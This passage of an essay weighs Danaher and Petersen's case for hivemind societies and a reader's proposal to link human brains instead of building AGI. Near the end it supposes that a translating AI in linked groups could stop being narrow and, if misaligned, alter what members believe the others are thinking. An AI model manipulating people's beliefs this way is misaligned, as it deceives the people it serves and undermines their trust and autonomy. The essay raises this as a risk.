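Danaher and Petersen think people should be much less afraid of such a collective (*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*). They distinguish two ways a group can be unified. Rational unity means that its members share beliefs, aims and plans, as a close couple or a good team does to some extent. Phenomenological unity means that they share experiences, so that in some sense they see or feel the same thing. Both come in degrees. At the extreme, the members would dissolve into the group and no longer have separate moral importance.

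Their first argument is only that people should be open to hiveminds. Many Europeans in the late 1700s accepted slavery and thought women should have fewer rights than men. Moral beliefs have changed greatly since then, so people today should expect some of their own beliefs to be wrong, perhaps including their belief in the importance of the individual. This is a fair reason to consider hiveminds, but the examples count against them, because ending slavery and giving women equal rights made societies take more individuals seriously.

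The second argument is that a hivemind could be desirable, for four reasons:

1. People value intimacy, and sharing experiences would remove the last barrier between them.
2. Modern science already needs large teams, and more unified groups could solve harder problems.
3. People who no longer saw themselves as separate would be less selfish.
4. Joining something larger can give life meaning, and the group could outlive its members.

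The second reason is the strongest for anyone worried about existential risk, but it is a reason to cooperate better, not necessarily to give up individuality. Scientists on a large team are useful partly because they know different things and criticise each other. The third reason holds only if the group includes everyone, since members of a smaller hivemind might be unselfish towards each other and ruthless towards outsiders.

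Danaher and Petersen also answer three objections. The first is that people can't simply abandon individuality. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that a person with one body has to settle on one plan of action, whatever they believe about the self. Danaher and Petersen reply that this is necessary only given current technology, as Korsgaard accepted, and that some people already have little sense of a continuous self. The reply shows that hiveminds may be possible, but they would still be hard to build without pressuring people, because most are attached to their own lives.

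Another objection is that communist and nationalist regimes have already tried to put the group first, with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, and that earlier attempts at unity may have failed because the technology didn't exist. The second point isn't very reassuring, because people's stubborn separateness was one of the things that limited those regimes, and the technology would remove it.

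The last objection is that perhaps nobody can validly consent to give up their individuality, just as nobody can validly consent to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a partial hivemind could keep the freedom to withdraw, whereas a slave can't. Giving up individuality completely would be more like choosing euthanasia, which many people think a person can rationally do. They recommend trying moderate links before anything irreversible.

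This is good advice for someone deciding whether to join. It doesn't protect people who never join, since a group could recruit every member fairly and still dominate its neighbours. Danaher and Petersen also allow that consent might stop mattering once a society had largely become a hivemind. Anyone in that society who still wanted to live separately would have good reason to be frightened.

### Linked people instead of advanced AI

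A reader of niplav's essay proposed linking human brains as an alternative to AGI. The reader suggested that people could become superintelligent together and would need only narrow AI, to translate between the ways their brains represent ideas. The reader couldn't see how this would be dangerous, because humans are "already (presumably!) aligned on average to human values".

Most people share some basic motives, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, so a linked group would probably start with more of those motives than an AI trained from scratch. But the reader's premise is about the average, and people who share basic motives still fight wars over land, religion and who should rule.

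The first people to link their brains would be those who could afford it or cared enough to take the risk. They wouldn't be representative of humanity, and they might want very different things from everyone else. BrainNet avoided this problem by giving all three players the same goal.

Values could also change after people joined. Sotala and Valpola warn that merging might create preferences that none of the members had before, even without the value drift that an AI partner might cause. They imagine two communists who merge to promote communism, study it more closely and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They have only lost some time if they can separate, but otherwise one of them may have to give up their view permanently.

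The narrow AI may not stay narrow, because translating between two brains would require it to learn how each person represents complicated ideas. Lyreskog and colleagues expect large linked groups to need a computer that organises everyone's contributions, and they think it might become a "co-thinker" that adds ideas of its own. A misaligned system could change what each member believed the others were thinking, and the owner of a perfectly obedient system could use it to do the same.

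Linking people would make advanced AI unnecessary only if everyone else stopped building it. To use linked people instead, companies would have to wait for brain links with perhaps a thousand times as many connections as today's implants, and then for each new member to spend months learning to use one. A company that didn't want to wait could run a thousand copies of its best model the same day.
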